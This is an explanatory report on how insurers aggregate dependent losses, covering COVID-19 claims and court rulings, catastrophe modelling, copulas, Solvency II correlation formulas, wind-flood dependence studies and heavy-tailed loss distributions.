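Much of the forecast error seems to come from claims that were expected after 2020. Lloyd's had expected insurers to pay only about $28 billion in 2020, on policies such as event cancellation, property and travel. It expected further claims later, from lawsuits against directors and professional advisers and from unpaid debts, as the economic damage spread. But non-life insurers announced only $1.2 billion of further losses in the first nine months of 2021, and Allianz's *Covid-19 losses settle, but pandemic effects linger* (2022) reports that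 liability claims were still limited in mid-2022. Governments had kept many companies solvent with loans and grants, and some, including Britain's, had also agreed to reinsure trade credit insurers.

Policy limits also capped the losses. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes the explanation that insurers had sold a limited amount of cover for cancelled events and government closures, and that $40 billion in losses had nearly exhausted it. A line of insurance can't lose more than the sum of its policy limits, even if every policy pays in full.

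Life insurers had the opposite experience. Their losses grew after the first year, and company announcements captured them poorly. RGA's *Global Claims COVID-19 Pulse Survey 2021* (2021), from a large life reinsurer, cites conservative estimates of $40 billion to $60 billion for life insurance and reinsurance worldwide, several times the reported $9 billion. US data make the higher range plausible. Ross and Woleben (2022) found that American life insurers paid net death benefits of $73.7 billion in 2019, $85.5 billion in 2020 and $94.5 billion in 2021. Payments in 2020 and 2021 together were about $33 billion higher than they would have been at the 2019 level. Not all of this was a loss from COVID-19, since people may have bought more cover and insurers had already set aside money for some of these deaths.

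If RGA's range is right, life insurance lost more than all other lines combined, and the whole industry lost roughly $75 billion to $95 billion. The losses would have been larger if the people who died had been as heavily insured as the rest of the population. ThinkAdvisor (2020) reports a Society of Actuaries estimate that deaths among Americans with group life insurance, usually provided by an employer, were 12.9% above the expected level from April to August 2020, compared with 21.9% for the whole US population. The disease mostly killed older people, many of whom had retired and no longer had such policies. Companies that pay pensions and annuities also save money when older customers die early.

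No later count seems to have replaced Howden's. Feller (2025), in *COVID Costs*, still cites $44 billion, but as the cost to US property and casualty insurers alone, and gives a possible global total of more than $200 billion. Howden's $44 billion was global and included life insurance. The $200 billion appears to be the Lloyd's forecast of $203 billion for claims and investment losses combined.

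### Whether the double loss came true

The investment loss lasted only a few months. Lloyd's reported in *Preliminary Results 2020* that the market's stocks and corporate bonds lost heavily in the first quarter but recovered by the end of the year. Its government bonds gained as central banks eased monetary policy. Lloyd's earned 2.9% on its investments in 2020, down from 4.8% in 2019.

COVID-19 claims cost Lloyd's £3.4 billion after reinsurance. Without them, it would have made an underwriting profit of £0.8 billion, but it made an underwriting loss of £2.7 billion. Investment income of £2.3 billion offset most of that, and after other costs the market lost £0.9 billion overall. It ended the year with 11% more capital than it started with, partly because its members paid in more to cover their losses.

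Lloyd's had forecast its own claims much more accurately than the industry's. Its claims after reinsurance were £3.4 billion (about $4.4 billion), just above the range it had given in May, although that range assumed that restrictions would last only until the end of June. Before reinsurance, Lloyd's expected to pay customers £6.2 billion.

Howden attributes the recovery in asset prices to government spending and central bank support. Insurers also raised more than $26 billion of new capital in the 18 months after the first lockdowns. Most claims take months or years to settle, so insurers could usually wait for prices to recover. AIG could not wait in 2008, because its contracts required it to hand over cash as prices fell.

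The rescue may have hurt insurers later. Supply shortages and a rapid rebound in demand contributed to the inflation of 2021 and 2022. That inflation made houses and cars more expensive to repair, and it led to higher interest rates, which lowered the value of insurers' bonds. The pandemic was only one of several causes of the inflation, so there is no good way to estimate how much of this damage to attribute to it.

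### Claims that fell

Lockdowns also prevented losses. People drove less, so they had fewer accidents. Howden reports that in the United States, losses from both personal and commercial motor liability fell by more than 5% in 2020, after years of growth. Product liability losses fell by a similar amount, and workers' compensation insurers paid for fewer workplace accidents. Worldwide, economic losses from man-made disasters, such as industrial fires and explosions, fell from $5 billion in the first half of 2019 to $3 billion a year later, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re in Insurance Journal (2020).

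Courts also closed, which delayed expensive verdicts. The median of the 50 largest US jury awards fell from more than $100 million before the pandemic to about $20 million in 2020. Howden notes that most insurers kept their estimates of future losses at pre-pandemic levels because many cases were still waiting to be heard. Motor insurers' savings were also partly temporary, because spare parts became more expensive in 2021.

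An insurer that sold both motor and event cancellation cover was therefore better diversified in the pandemic than in an ordinary year, when the two are almost unrelated. But few insurers had the right mix. Motor insurance made up only about 2% of premiums at Lloyd's, which reported no material benefit from lower claims.

### How contract wording linked the claims

A business interruption policy usually pays only if something has damaged the property. Many small businesses in Britain had policies that also covered closures without damage, such as those caused by an infectious disease nearby. Insurance Journal (2023) describes one pub whose owners lost tens of thousands of pounds within weeks of the first lockdown and claimed on such a policy. Thousands of other businesses also claimed, and many insurers refused to pay.

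The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers' conduct, took eight insurers to court to settle what 21 sample policies meant. According to JD Supra (2021), the outcome could affect about 700 types of policy, more than 60 insurers and 370,000 policyholders.

A typical disease clause covered losses resulting from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that they didn't have to pay because the government would have ordered the lockdown even if nobody within those 25 miles had caught COVID-19. The same argument applies to the area around any other premises in the country, which leads to the odd conclusion that the cases in each area caused nothing, although all the cases together caused the lockdown.

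The judges rejected this argument in the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). They accepted that each person's illness was a separate occurrence and that the clause covered only occurrences within the radius. But they held that every case in the country by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure, so one case within the radius was enough. A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers almost 2,000 square miles, and most British businesses would have had a case within that distance by late March 2020.

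Suppose two pubs 100 miles apart both have this clause. In an ordinary year their disease claims are almost independent, because a local outbreak near one doesn't close the other. In a national lockdown, insurers would have to pay both pubs under the Supreme Court's reading of the clause, but neither under their own. The pubs' losses are the same either way, so whether the two claims coincided depended on a legal question that nobody had settled when the insurers sold the policies.

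The ruling also overturned the Orient-Express decision, which had limited insurers' losses in widespread disasters. Paul Hastings' *U.K. Supreme Court Rules on FCA Business Interruption Insurance Test Case* explains that the case concerned a New Orleans hotel's losses from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. The insurer successfully argued that it didn't have to pay for income the hotel would have lost even if it had been intact, because few guests would have come to a ruined city. Under that rule, a hotel could recover more if it alone was damaged than if the area around it was damaged too.

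The Supreme Court said the decision was wrong. According to IISTL's *No Joy for Insurers* (2021), the court reasoned that the damage to the hotel and the damage to the city were each enough to cause the loss. Both could count as causes, even though the loss would still have happened if only one had occurred. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, had ruled the other way in the original case, one as a judge and the other as an arbitrator.

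By March 2023, British insurers had accepted 43,027 claims and paid about £1.7 billion, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). They would have paid more without the furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of employees who could not work. In *Gatwick Investment Ltd and others (Appellants) v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026), the UK Supreme Court allowed insurers to deduct these payments from claims. 7KBW's *Supreme Court judgment in furlough appeal* (2026) puts the deductions at about £1 billion.

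American insurers fared better. Howden found that US courts had mostly ruled for them by the end of 2021, even where a policy had no virus exclusion. Within Europe, outcomes also depended on how policies were worded. A hotel group with properties in five countries claimed about €160 million, but its global policy excluded COVID-19 losses. Brick Court Chambers (2026), a group of London barristers, reports that the judge declined to correct the policy and dismissed the claims.

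Some specialists had known for years that laws and contracts could create dependence. *Risk aggregation, dependence structure and diversification benefit* (2008), by Bürgi, Dacorogna and Iles of the reinsurer SCOR, gave the example of fire insurance in Germany and France. Both countries belong to the European Union, so changes in law can raise the cost of claims in both at about the same time, even though a fire in one doesn't cause fires in the other.

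### One event or many?

Insurers passed part of their losses to reinsurers and then argued with them over how many events had occurred. Under many reinsurance contracts, the reinsurer pays only the part of the insurer's losses from each event that exceeds a fixed deductible. Suppose the deductible is $1 million and an insurer has paid $400,000 on each of 25 cancelled conferences. The reinsurer owes nothing if each cancellation counts as a separate event, but $9 million if all 25 losses arose from one event.

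The insurer WRBC paid for 174 cancelled or postponed conferences and similar gatherings in England and six US states. Its reinsurance covered six classes of business, from fine art to political violence, with a $1 million deductible per event. HFW's *High Court considers meaning of 'event' in contingency excess of loss reinsurance* explains that the reinsurers wanted to apply the deductible to each conference separately, while WRBC grouped the losses by state or country and claimed about $61 million. Neither side argued that the whole pandemic was one event. In April 2026, a judge decided that the event in each place was the first government restriction on large gatherings. According to 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited* (2026), WRBC recovered about $49.5 million plus interest, though the reinsurers have since filed an appeal.

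Under a different contract, the outbreak itself could be the event. After paying nurseries that closed in March 2020, the insurer Covéa claimed on its property catastrophe reinsurance. 7KBW's *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance Plc* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal confirmed Covéa could recover such losses. The judges accepted that the sudden outbreak in the UK was a "coherent and discrete happening", as quoted in Estates Gazette, and so could count as a catastrophe although it damaged no property.

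### Exclusions and public backstops

In the second half of 2020, many insurers at Lloyd's adopted clauses that exclude or limit cover for communicable diseases. Howden expected these exclusions to greatly reduce losses for property and event cancellation insurers if later variants of the virus caused new shutdowns.

Excluding pandemics from policies protects insurers from a repeat, but it leaves restaurants, theaters and other businesses to bear the losses, all at the same time. Spreading the risk more widely doesn't help much when a pandemic affects every country. Insurers therefore asked governments to cover losses too large for the industry. Lloyd's proposed a public-private reinsurance scheme called "Black Swan" for pandemics and other shocks that disrupt many businesses. In November 2020, Carnegie-Brown complained that it was hard to get governments' attention.

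A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, so it can spread losses over time even if it can't spread them across places. But an insurer with a government backstop may take on more risk, and a government that has promised to pay for closures may hesitate to order them.

After September 11, insurers had also excluded terrorism from many policies, and in 2002 the US Congress set up a program to share the losses from large attacks. A 2020 bill to create a similar program for pandemics did not pass.

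### September 11 and Katrina

The September 11 attacks had already shown that one event could cause losses in separate lines of insurance. Bürgi and colleagues list claims for damaged buildings, interrupted businesses, deaths and cars parked under the World Trade Center, while a falling stock market reduced the value of insurers' assets. Insurers had assumed that one event could not bring down both towers.

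However, the policies involved were close together, so an insurer could in principle have drawn a circle around the towers and added up everything it covered inside. A map would have been much less useful in the pandemic, because a life policy in Ohio, a pub in Leeds and a trade fair in Las Vegas were nowhere near each other.

Hurricane Katrina's wind and storm surge led to the failure of New Orleans's levees in 2005, and the city flooded. Most property policies covered wind, but many excluded flood. Many homeowners had to sue, and a federal appeals court upheld insurers' flood exclusions in 2007, so Bürgi and colleagues are too generous when they write that most insurers paid for flood damage anyway out of goodwill. Still, insurers often did pay when they couldn't separate wind damage from water damage, so an exclusion didn't reliably limit what they might owe.

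### Tail dependence or one event with many policies?

Bürgi and colleagues observed that a large disaster can produce claims in many lines of insurance, while a year with few natural catastrophes is no reason to expect a good year for fire insurance. A copula with upper tail dependence describes this pattern, in which losses are dependent in the worst years but not in ordinary ones. The pandemic fits the pattern, but one could also call it a single event whose claims should never have been counted as separate risks.

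Both descriptions can be correct, because a single event that strikes several lines is one way to produce tail dependence. Suppose that in 1% of years a pandemic with lockdowns causes extreme losses in both event cancellation and business interruption. In the remaining years, each line independently has a 1% chance of an equally extreme loss from its own causes. If one line has an extreme year, the chance that the other does too is 51%. If we raise the threshold for an extreme loss so that each line's own causes exceed it in only 0.1% of years, but a pandemic still always does, that chance rises to 91%.

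But if the threshold is higher than the losses a pandemic can cause, the dependence disappears. Non-life insurers lost about $35 billion to COVID-19, less than half the cost of Katrina. The most extreme years for property insurers probably come from hurricanes and earthquakes, which have little effect on life insurers. The coefficient of tail dependence between property and life insurance, in the strict sense, could therefore be zero, even though the pandemic caused large losses in both. The coefficient between event cancellation insurance and insurance against closures is more likely to be positive, because another pandemic is probably the worst event for both.

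Data from past pandemics can't establish how closely losses on different kinds of insurance are linked. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more, but governments did not respond with lockdowns like those of 2020, so there was no comparable wave of cancelled events or closed businesses. The link between life insurance and event cancellation losses depended on how governments chose to respond, and they may choose differently next time.

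An insurer can prepare without knowing the coefficient by imagining one pandemic with national closures and adding up what it would owe on all its policies, across every line of insurance. Insurers call this total an accumulation. In 2019 a British insurer could have calculated it for its disease clauses, but it would have needed two totals, one for each way a court might read the clauses.

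## How do catastrophe modelers and reinsurers combine losses from different perils?

A bad year of weather may bring several storms, a flood and a long freeze, in a combination that has never occurred before. Insurers and reinsurers therefore use catastrophe models, which are computer programs that simulate thousands of years of disasters and estimate the claims in each year. Most models cover one peril or a few closely related ones, so users have to combine the results themselves. They have commonly assumed that losses from different perils are independent.

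### From simulated disasters to an exceedance curve

Past claims predict next year's car accidents well but hurricanes poorly, because the records for a stretch of coast may contain one severe hurricane or none. Until the 1960s, property insurers tracked their exposure by sticking tacks in a wall map, according to Zhao's (2010) *Modeling Dependence in Catastrophe Risk Portfolio and Optimizing Capital Loading*, a thesis written at the reinsurer PartnerRe. Computer models of catastrophes appeared around 1990, and insurers took much more interest in them after Hurricane Andrew left eleven companies insolvent in 1992.

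Zhao divides a catastrophe model into four parts. The hazard part simulates storms or earthquakes with realistic frequencies, paths and strengths, and calculates the wind speed or shaking at each location. The inventory lists the insured buildings, with their location, age, height and construction type. The vulnerability part estimates the resulting damage as a share of each building's value. The loss part applies the policies' deductibles and limits to calculate what the insurer would pay.

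The result is a long table of simulated years with the total claims in each. Sorting the years by total claims gives the exceedance curve, which shows the probability that a year's claims will exceed any given amount. In a table of 10,000 years, the 50th-largest total is the 1-in-200 loss, the level that European regulators use to set capital.

*A catastrophe model for insurance losses due to freeze events* (Koumoutsaris, 2017) estimates losses from burst pipes in the United Kingdom. The model divides the country into 170 squares and uses 51 years of daily temperatures. For each square and winter, Koumoutsaris added up the degrees below zero over each unbroken run of freezing days and kept the largest total. He then fitted a distribution to each square, linked the squares with a copula, simulated 10,000 winters and converted the cold into claims. The model put the winter of 1962–63 at roughly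 a 1-in-80-year event. It estimated the 1-in-200-year loss at £1.1 billion, compared with actual losses of £50 million to £300 million a year over the previous decade.

Even this model of a single peril relies heavily on assumptions about dependence. Koumoutsaris used a vine copula, which models the dependence among many variables by combining copulas that each link only two. With 170 squares, there are 14,365 of these links and only 51 winters of data to estimate them from. The model passed a goodness-of-fit test, but this is weak evidence about its tail because the record is so short. Simulating 10,000 winters gives a smooth curve but adds no information about real winters.

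### Putting two perils in the same year

Modelers can link two perils by simulating both from the same event. A storm model can calculate both wind speed and the height of the sea from one simulated track, so claims for wind and coastal flooding occur together when the storm would cause both. *What if it's a perfect storm?* (Hillier, Perkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that the modeling firm Verisk does this for Britain but has a separate model for inland flooding. A modeler could also simulate shared climate conditions, such as an unusually stormy winter, and then use them to generate that winter's windstorms and floods. Either method needs a model that covers both perils and the mechanism that connects them.

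If separate models simulate the losses from each peril, an analyst can link them by reordering the simulated years. Suppose each model simulates 1,000 years. The ten worst years for wind cost 300, 250, 220, 200, 180, 160, 150, 140, 130 and 120, and the remaining 990 years cost 20 each. The ten worst for flood cost 200, 160, 140, 120, 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the remaining 990 cost 10 each. The 1-in-200 loss is the fifth largest for each peril, 180 for wind and 100 for flood.

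The analyst now adds the columns row by row. The table shows the five largest totals for two orderings of the flood column.

| Rank of the yearly total | Severe wind and flood years never coincide | Worst wind year meets worst flood year, and so on down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 500 |
| 2 | 260 | 410 |
| 3 | 230 | 360 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 |
| 5 (the 1-in-200 loss) | 210 | 280 |

The 1-in-200 total rises by a third, from 210 to 280. Only the order of the entries has changed, so each peril has the same distribution as before and the average total is the same. If the perils were independent, the first ordering would be typical, since there would be a 90% chance that none of the ten severe flood years fell in a severe wind year.

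Analysts can use a copula to choose an ordering between these extremes. They draw 1,000 pairs of percentiles from the copula and rank the wind and flood percentiles separately. If one pair contains the third-highest wind percentile and the 40th-highest flood percentile, they put the third-largest wind loss and the 40th-largest flood loss in the same year. Repeating this for every pair gives the losses the copula's dependence.

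### Adding up in stages

Few copulas are flexible enough to describe many perils or lines of business well at once, so an insurer can combine them in a hierarchy instead. The analyst joins two lines with a copula, adds their losses, treats the sum as a single risk, and joins it with the next line or with another sum. Five lines need only four copulas this way, although they form ten pairs.

*Copula-Based Risk Aggregation and the Significance of Reinsurance* (2025) applies this method to five lines of Australian insurance, starting with the most strongly dependent pair. It first joins household insurance with fire insurance, then liability insurance with compulsory motor liability insurance. The third step adds motor damage to the household and fire group, and the last step combines the two groups. Before reinsurance, the best-fitting copulas had tail dependence in the first three steps, but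 the last step used a Gaussian copula, which has none. The insurer's two main groups of business would therefore rarely have their worst quarters together.

However, the estimates rest on 26 quarters of data, far too few to establish whether the groups have their extreme quarters together.

A hierarchy determines the distribution of the grand total, but not how each line in one group relates to each line in another. Analysts usually fill this gap by assuming that once a group's total is known, how it splits among the group's lines has no bearing on the rest of the business. Under this assumption, a given quarterly loss in the household and fire group has the same implications for motor claims whether it came from a hailstorm, which also dents cars, or a factory fire, which doesn't. The assumption doesn't affect the grand total, but it matters if a reinsurance contract covers only one of the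 lines.

### The regulator's formula

Many insurers don't simulate joint losses to calculate their required capital. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, a company must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. It may use its own model if its regulator approves, and otherwise it uses a standard formula. The formula sets a capital charge for each risk and combines the charges in the same way as standard deviations. For two charges A and B with correlation r, the total is

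√(A² + B² + 2rAB).

With charges of 180 for wind and 100 for flood, the total is 206 if r is 0 and 280 if r is 1, close to the two results in the table above. If r is 0.25, the total is 227.

The EU's 2009 directive sets the correlation between market risk and non-life insurance risk at 0.25, and between life and non-life insurance risk at 0. The detailed rules that followed combine windstorm, flood, earthquake, hail and subsidence risks as if they were uncorrelated. The standard formula therefore gives an insurer full credit for diversifying between wind and flood. It also gives full credit for diversifying between life and property insurance, although the pandemic caused losses in both.

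The formula is exact if losses follow a joint normal distribution and the charges measure losses above the average. It can be badly wrong for rare, severe losses. Suppose wind and flood each cause a loss of 100 in 0.4% of years and no loss in other years. Each peril's 1-in-200 loss is zero, so the formula gives a combined loss of zero whatever the correlation. But if the two never strike in the same year, the insurer loses 100 in 0.8% of years, so its true 1-in-200 loss is 100.

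If the two perils always strike together, the 1-in-200 loss goes back to zero, because the insurer loses 200 in only 0.4% of years, which is less than once in 200 years. Zhao describes expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, as a remedy. Over the worst 0.5% of years, it is 80 for each peril alone, 100 for the two combined if they never coincide and 160 if they always do. Swiss regulators base their capital requirement on a version of expected shortfall.

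### How a shared number of storms links wind and rain

Whether zero is the right correlation for wind and flood depends on the weather. In February 2022, the storms Dudley, Eunice and Franklin brought damaging winds and inland flooding to Britain and north-western Europe within nine days, and cost insurers £2.5 billion to £4.2 billion. Yet Araullo (2026) reports in *Gallagher Re, Newcastle University tackle Europe's compound risk blind spot* that most models still assessed wind and rain separately in March 2026.

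Jones, Stephenson and Priestley (2026), in *Collective risk modelling of multi-peril events*, point out that yearly losses from wind and rain both depend on how many storms arrive, which is a reason to doubt that they are independent. Even if a storm's wind has no relation to its rain, a year with many storms will tend to have more of both.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose that N storms arrive in a year. Each adds an amount to the year's wind total, with mean a and standard deviation s, and an amount to its rain total, with mean b and standard deviation t. All these amounts are independent of one another and of N. In a year with N storms, the expected totals are Na and Nb. These rise and fall together as N varies, and nothing else connects them, so the covariance between the yearly totals is

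Var(N) × ab.

The variance of the wind total has two parts, one from differences between storms and one from the changing number of storms:

E(N) × s² + Var(N) × a².

The rain total has the same form, with b and t. Now write D for Var(N)/E(N), the dispersion of the storm count. It equals 1 if storms arrive independently of one another, and it is higher if they cluster in certain years. Write J for a/s and K for b/t, the signal-to-noise ratios of wind and rain. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation between the yearly totals:

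DJK / √((1 + DJ²)(1 + DK²)).

If D is 1.5 and both ratios are 1, the correlation is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. If both ratios are 0.3, it is 0.12. The same clustering of storms can therefore produce a strong or weak correlation, depending on how much storms differ from each other.

Insurers don't pay for weather too mild to cause damage, so Jones and colleagues count only the part of a gust or a rainfall total that exceeds a threshold, as a rough proxy for damage. Raising the threshold lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, because most storms then score zero and a few score highly. For example, if the excess follows an exponential distribution, the ratio is 1 when every storm exceeds the threshold and 0.3 when only one in six does. That drop reduces the correlation from 0.6 to 0.12, even though the number of storms varies as much as before (D is still 1.5). A busy season drives both perils, but it mostly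 links their moderate losses.

### When wind and rain offset each other

The formula can't give a negative correlation, so Jones and colleagues extended it twice. The first extension allows the wind and rain of the same storm to be correlated and adds that correlation to DJK in the numerator. The yearly totals can then be negatively correlated, but never more strongly than the wind and rain of a single storm.

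The second extension lets years differ, so that storms tend to be windy in one year and wet in another. This can have a large effect because it shifts every storm in a year in the same direction. Suppose there are 20 storms a year on average, with a dispersion of 1.5, ratios of 0.3 and no correlation within a storm. As before, the yearly totals have a correlation of 0.12. Now let the average severity of wind and of rain vary from year to year, with a variance only 5% as large as that between storms in the same year, and let the two averages have a correlation of -0.5. The correlation between the totals drops to -0.18. The effect of a weak shared influence grows with the number of storms, much as the effect of micro-correlations grows with the number of policies in a pool.

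They tested the three versions on an hourly reconstruction of European and North Atlantic weather from 1980 to 2020. For each storm that passed within 5 degrees of a location, they recorded the strongest gust and the total rainfall there. With no thresholds, the yearly wind and rain totals had a strong positive correlation almost everywhere, and all three versions reproduced it. With thresholds of 20 meters per second and 20 millimeters, the correlation became negative over much of the European mainland. With the basic formula, the correlation only fell toward zero, and the first extension produced a few slightly negative values. The second extension reproduced the broad pattern. For France as a whole, the correlation turned negative above thresholds of about 18 meters per second and 18 millimeters.

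The likely explanation is how fast the storms move. A slow storm has more time to drop rain on one place, while the strongest gusts tend to come with fast storms. In France, storms that brought more than 100 millimeters of rain typically stayed near a location for over 40 hours, while those with gusts above 37 meters per second usually passed in less than 20. Many of the wettest storms came from the Mediterranean, but the windiest came mostly from the Atlantic. A year whose weather favors one type may therefore have fewer storms of the other.

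The negative correlations are less certain than they appear on the maps. With 41 years of data, a negative correlation has to be below about -0.31 to be statistically significant, and at the highest thresholds most locations did not reach that level. The success of the second extension is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the extension takes each year's average severity of wind and rain from the same data it is supposed to explain. The evidence that positive correlation fades at high thresholds is stronger than the evidence that it turns negative, but the fading alone is enough to rule out estimating the dependence of severe losses from ordinary weather.

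### Why other studies found positive dependence

Two earlier studies reached a different conclusion. *Seasonal impact-based mapping of compound hazards* (Hillier and Dixon, 2021) used 600 winters simulated by a seasonal forecasting system. *Co-occurring wintertime flooding and extreme wind over Europe* (Bloomfield, Hillier and colleagues, 2023) used weather records and climate simulations, and studied periods from one day to a whole winter.

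| Study | What it compared | Area | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillier and Dixon | Extreme gusts and total rain, October to March | Squares of 1 degree | Over most of Europe, extreme wind is more severe in wet winters |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Gusts, rain and river flow, October to March | Great Britain as a whole | Correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between gusts and rain, and 0.2 to 0.4 between indices of damage |
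| Jones and colleagues | Gusts and rain above thresholds in tracked storms, by calendar year | Single locations | Positive without thresholds, often negative over land with high ones |

The difference between winters and calendar years matters little, since Jones and colleagues found much the same pattern with winters. The measure of rain matters more. Hillier and Dixon compared extreme wind with all the rain of a winter, while Jones and colleagues counted only heavy rain from individual storms. Many floods happen when weeks of moderate rain soak the ground and a further storm then makes rivers overflow. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the correlation between gusts and river flow was about 0.4 from day to day but about 0.65 over periods of 40 to 60 days, probably because soils take that long to become saturated.

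The size of the area also affects how closely wind and flood losses are related. The strongest winds usually occur south of a storm's center and the heaviest rain north or east of it, so one storm can cause wind damage in one part of a country and flooding in another. Heavy rain can also flood places far downstream. An insurer with policies throughout Britain would therefore see more dependence than a study of single locations would find. But area can't explain the whole disagreement, because the correlation for France was negative even when Jones and colleagues added up the entire region.

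Finally, Bloomfield and colleagues used rank correlation, which depends only on how the winters rank, so the margin by which a winter breaks a record has no effect. Jones and colleagues used ordinary correlation, so a few years with exceptional wind and little rain could have lowered the correlations they found.

For insurers in Britain, the findings of positive correlation are probably the better guide. Bloomfield and colleagues checked them against the costs of wind and flood damage on the British rail network since 2006, and found correlations similar to those between gusts and river flow. They also cite an earlier study of insurance claims and weather records, in which wind and flood extremes coincided about 1.5 times as often as they would by chance. Both records are short, but they measure damage rather than weather. Insurers have less reason to assume that wind and flood losses rise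 together on the European mainland, where negative correlations were more widespread.

Bloomfield and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both found that dependence weakened as their measures moved from ordinary weather toward damage. But Venardos and Scudeler (2024), in *Windstorm and Flood correlation in UK*, found that the most severe British windstorms were the most correlated with extreme rain.

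Other perils may offset each other more reliably. *Multi-hazard dependencies can increase or decrease risk* (Hillier, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) found in the rail data that some hazards tend not to occur in the same season. An insurer that treated such hazards as independent would overstate its worst case and hold more capital than it needed.

### Testing for tail dependence

Bloomfield and colleagues' counts of extreme days in climate simulations allow a rough test of whether wind and flood are tail dependent, which none of these correlations shows. In about 230 simulated winters, indices of wind damage and flood damage were both among their worst 5% of days on 246 days, compared with the 103 expected under independence. Both were among their worst 1% on 14 days, or once in 16 years, compared with about four days, or once in 56 years, under independence.

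The chance that flood damage is extreme when wind damage is extreme therefore falls from 12% at the first level to 3.4% at the second. Such a fall is expected without tail dependence, even though joint extremes go from 2.4 times as frequent as under independence to 3.4 times. A Gaussian copula that matches the 246 days of joint extremes at the first level has a correlation of about 0.24 and predicts 17 days at the second. A Gumbel copula that matches the same 246 days predicts 35. The simulation has 14, which is much closer to the Gaussian figure. Stormy days come in clusters, so this count is less precise than 14 separate events would be, but it provides no evidence that a Gumbel copula is needed.

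There is more evidence on whether extreme winds strike different places in the same storm. In *Quantification of extremal dependence in spatial natural hazard footprints*, Dawkins and Stephenson used a weather model's reconstructions of 6,103 European windstorms over 35 winters. Each reconstruction, or footprint, gives the strongest gust at each of 14,872 locations over three days. Many modelers had assumed tail dependence between locations, sometimes only because other studies did.

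They estimated how the chance that one city has an extreme gust when another does changes as the threshold for "extreme" rises. Between the 1-in-100 and the 1-in-1,000 storm, this chance falls by nearly half for London and Amsterdam and by a factor of about five for London and Madrid. The chance would level off if the winds were tail dependent and fall by a factor of ten if they were independent. Both pairs lie between these two cases, so their winds are related but not tail dependent.

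Dawkins and Stephenson then fitted Gaussian and Gumbel copulas to pairs of locations across Europe and compared them with the footprints at the 1-in-100 level. The Gaussian copula reproduced the frequency of joint extremes well, apart from small errors in both directions for nearby locations. The Gumbel copula overstated that frequency at all distances, so an insurer using it would expect too many storms that damage both locations.

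Nearby locations are a partial exception. The data were compatible with tail dependence for 69% of the pairs within 50 kilometers of each other. The share fell to 30% for pairs 50 to 100 kilometers apart and to 3% for pairs 150 to 200 kilometers apart. A company whose policies are all in one city therefore can't rely on the results for Europe as a whole.

Dawkins and Stephenson suggest that the pattern comes from turbulence. The components of wind velocity in turbulent air roughly follow joint normal distributions, which have no tail dependence. Simulations supported this idea, but they could not prove it for wind speed, which combines two components. Dawkins and Stephenson tested only one copula with tail dependence, the Gumbel. It has a single parameter, so if dependence is strong among ordinary storms, the fitted copula must also have strong dependence among extreme ones. A more flexible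 copula might have fitted better.

Zhao found a similar result for North Atlantic windstorm losses in different regions. A Gaussian copula fitted best, and there was very little tail dependence. This was surprising because extreme storms might be expected to hit several regions at once. But the losses were simulated by a catastrophe model, so the result is only indirect evidence about real storms.

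Many storms missed a region entirely, which left many zeros in the loss data. Zhao therefore divided the storms into four groups, those that hit both regions, only the first, only the second or neither, and analyzed each group separately. The number of groups doubles with each added region, so the method soon becomes impractical.

These results don't carry over to other risks. Wind at two distant places seems to lack tail dependence because of how storms work. Losses from cancelled events and closed businesses, however, can peak in the same year because one government order can cause both. An insurer has to test for tail dependence where it has data, and look for a mechanism that could cause it where it doesn't. Test results apply only to the climate the data came from. In simulations of 2061 to 2080 with very high greenhouse gas emissions, Bloomfield and colleagues found 55 days on which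 wind and flood damage both exceeded the 1% levels of an earlier period, compared with 14 in that period.

### What the assumptions cost

Correlation between wind and flood losses modestly increases the capital an insurer needs. Hillier and colleagues combined simulated wind and flood losses for the whole British market. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.4 increased the 1-in-200 yearly loss after reinsurance by 7% to 10%, and raising it to 0.7 increased the loss by 10% to 12%. They preferred a Gaussian copula because it fitted the weather data best, and found that a Gumbel copula added only another one or two percentage points. For this market, ignoring dependence was therefore a much larger error than choosing the wrong copula.

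The 0.7 correlation may be too high, because it comes from measures of gusts, rain and river flow, whereas the correlation between Bloomfield and colleagues' indices of damage was at most about 0.4. But the copula may matter more than these results suggest. Hadzilacos, Li and colleagues (2021) had earlier found in *It's windy when it's wet* that a Student t copula could double the effect of correlation on the 1-in-200 loss after reinsurance.

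Dependence had a larger proportional effect after reinsurance than before it, about 10% compared with 6% in that earlier exercise. One likely reason is that reinsurance removes part of the largest single losses, many of them from windstorms. This leaves the insurer with wind and flood losses of more similar size, and correlation raises a total most when its parts are equal.

Total required capital rose by only 2% to 4% in the later study, because insurers also hold capital against car accidents, falling markets and other risks that have little to do with the weather. The increase is larger for a company with fewer of these other risks. When Hadzilacos and colleagues cut the other risks of a well-diversified insurer by 80%, a wind and flood correlation of 0.4 raised its required capital by 7.6% instead of 2.4%. They warned that insurers' models also understate the correlation between many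 other pairs of perils, and that several small omissions could together have a serious effect.

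## When does spreading risk make the outcome worse?

Correlation between losses reduces the benefit of diversification, but sharing losses can do harm even when they are independent. If the losses have heavy enough tails, an insurer that takes small shares of many is more likely to be ruined than one that takes all of a single loss. If many firms hold shares of the same risks, each may become safer while the chance that they all fail together rises.

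### Losses without a finite average

Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/√x, for any x above 1. The loss then has a 10% chance of exceeding 100 and a 1% chance of exceeding 10,000. It follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x^α and a lower α means a heavier tail. Here α is 0.5.

No premium is high enough to cover such a loss on average. A policy that paid at most 100 would have an expected payout of 19. Raising the limit to 10,000 would raise the expected payout to 199, and a limit of 1 million would raise it to 1,999. Because the expected payout grows without bound as the limit rises, the loss has an infinite mean, as does every Pareto distribution with an α of 1 or less.

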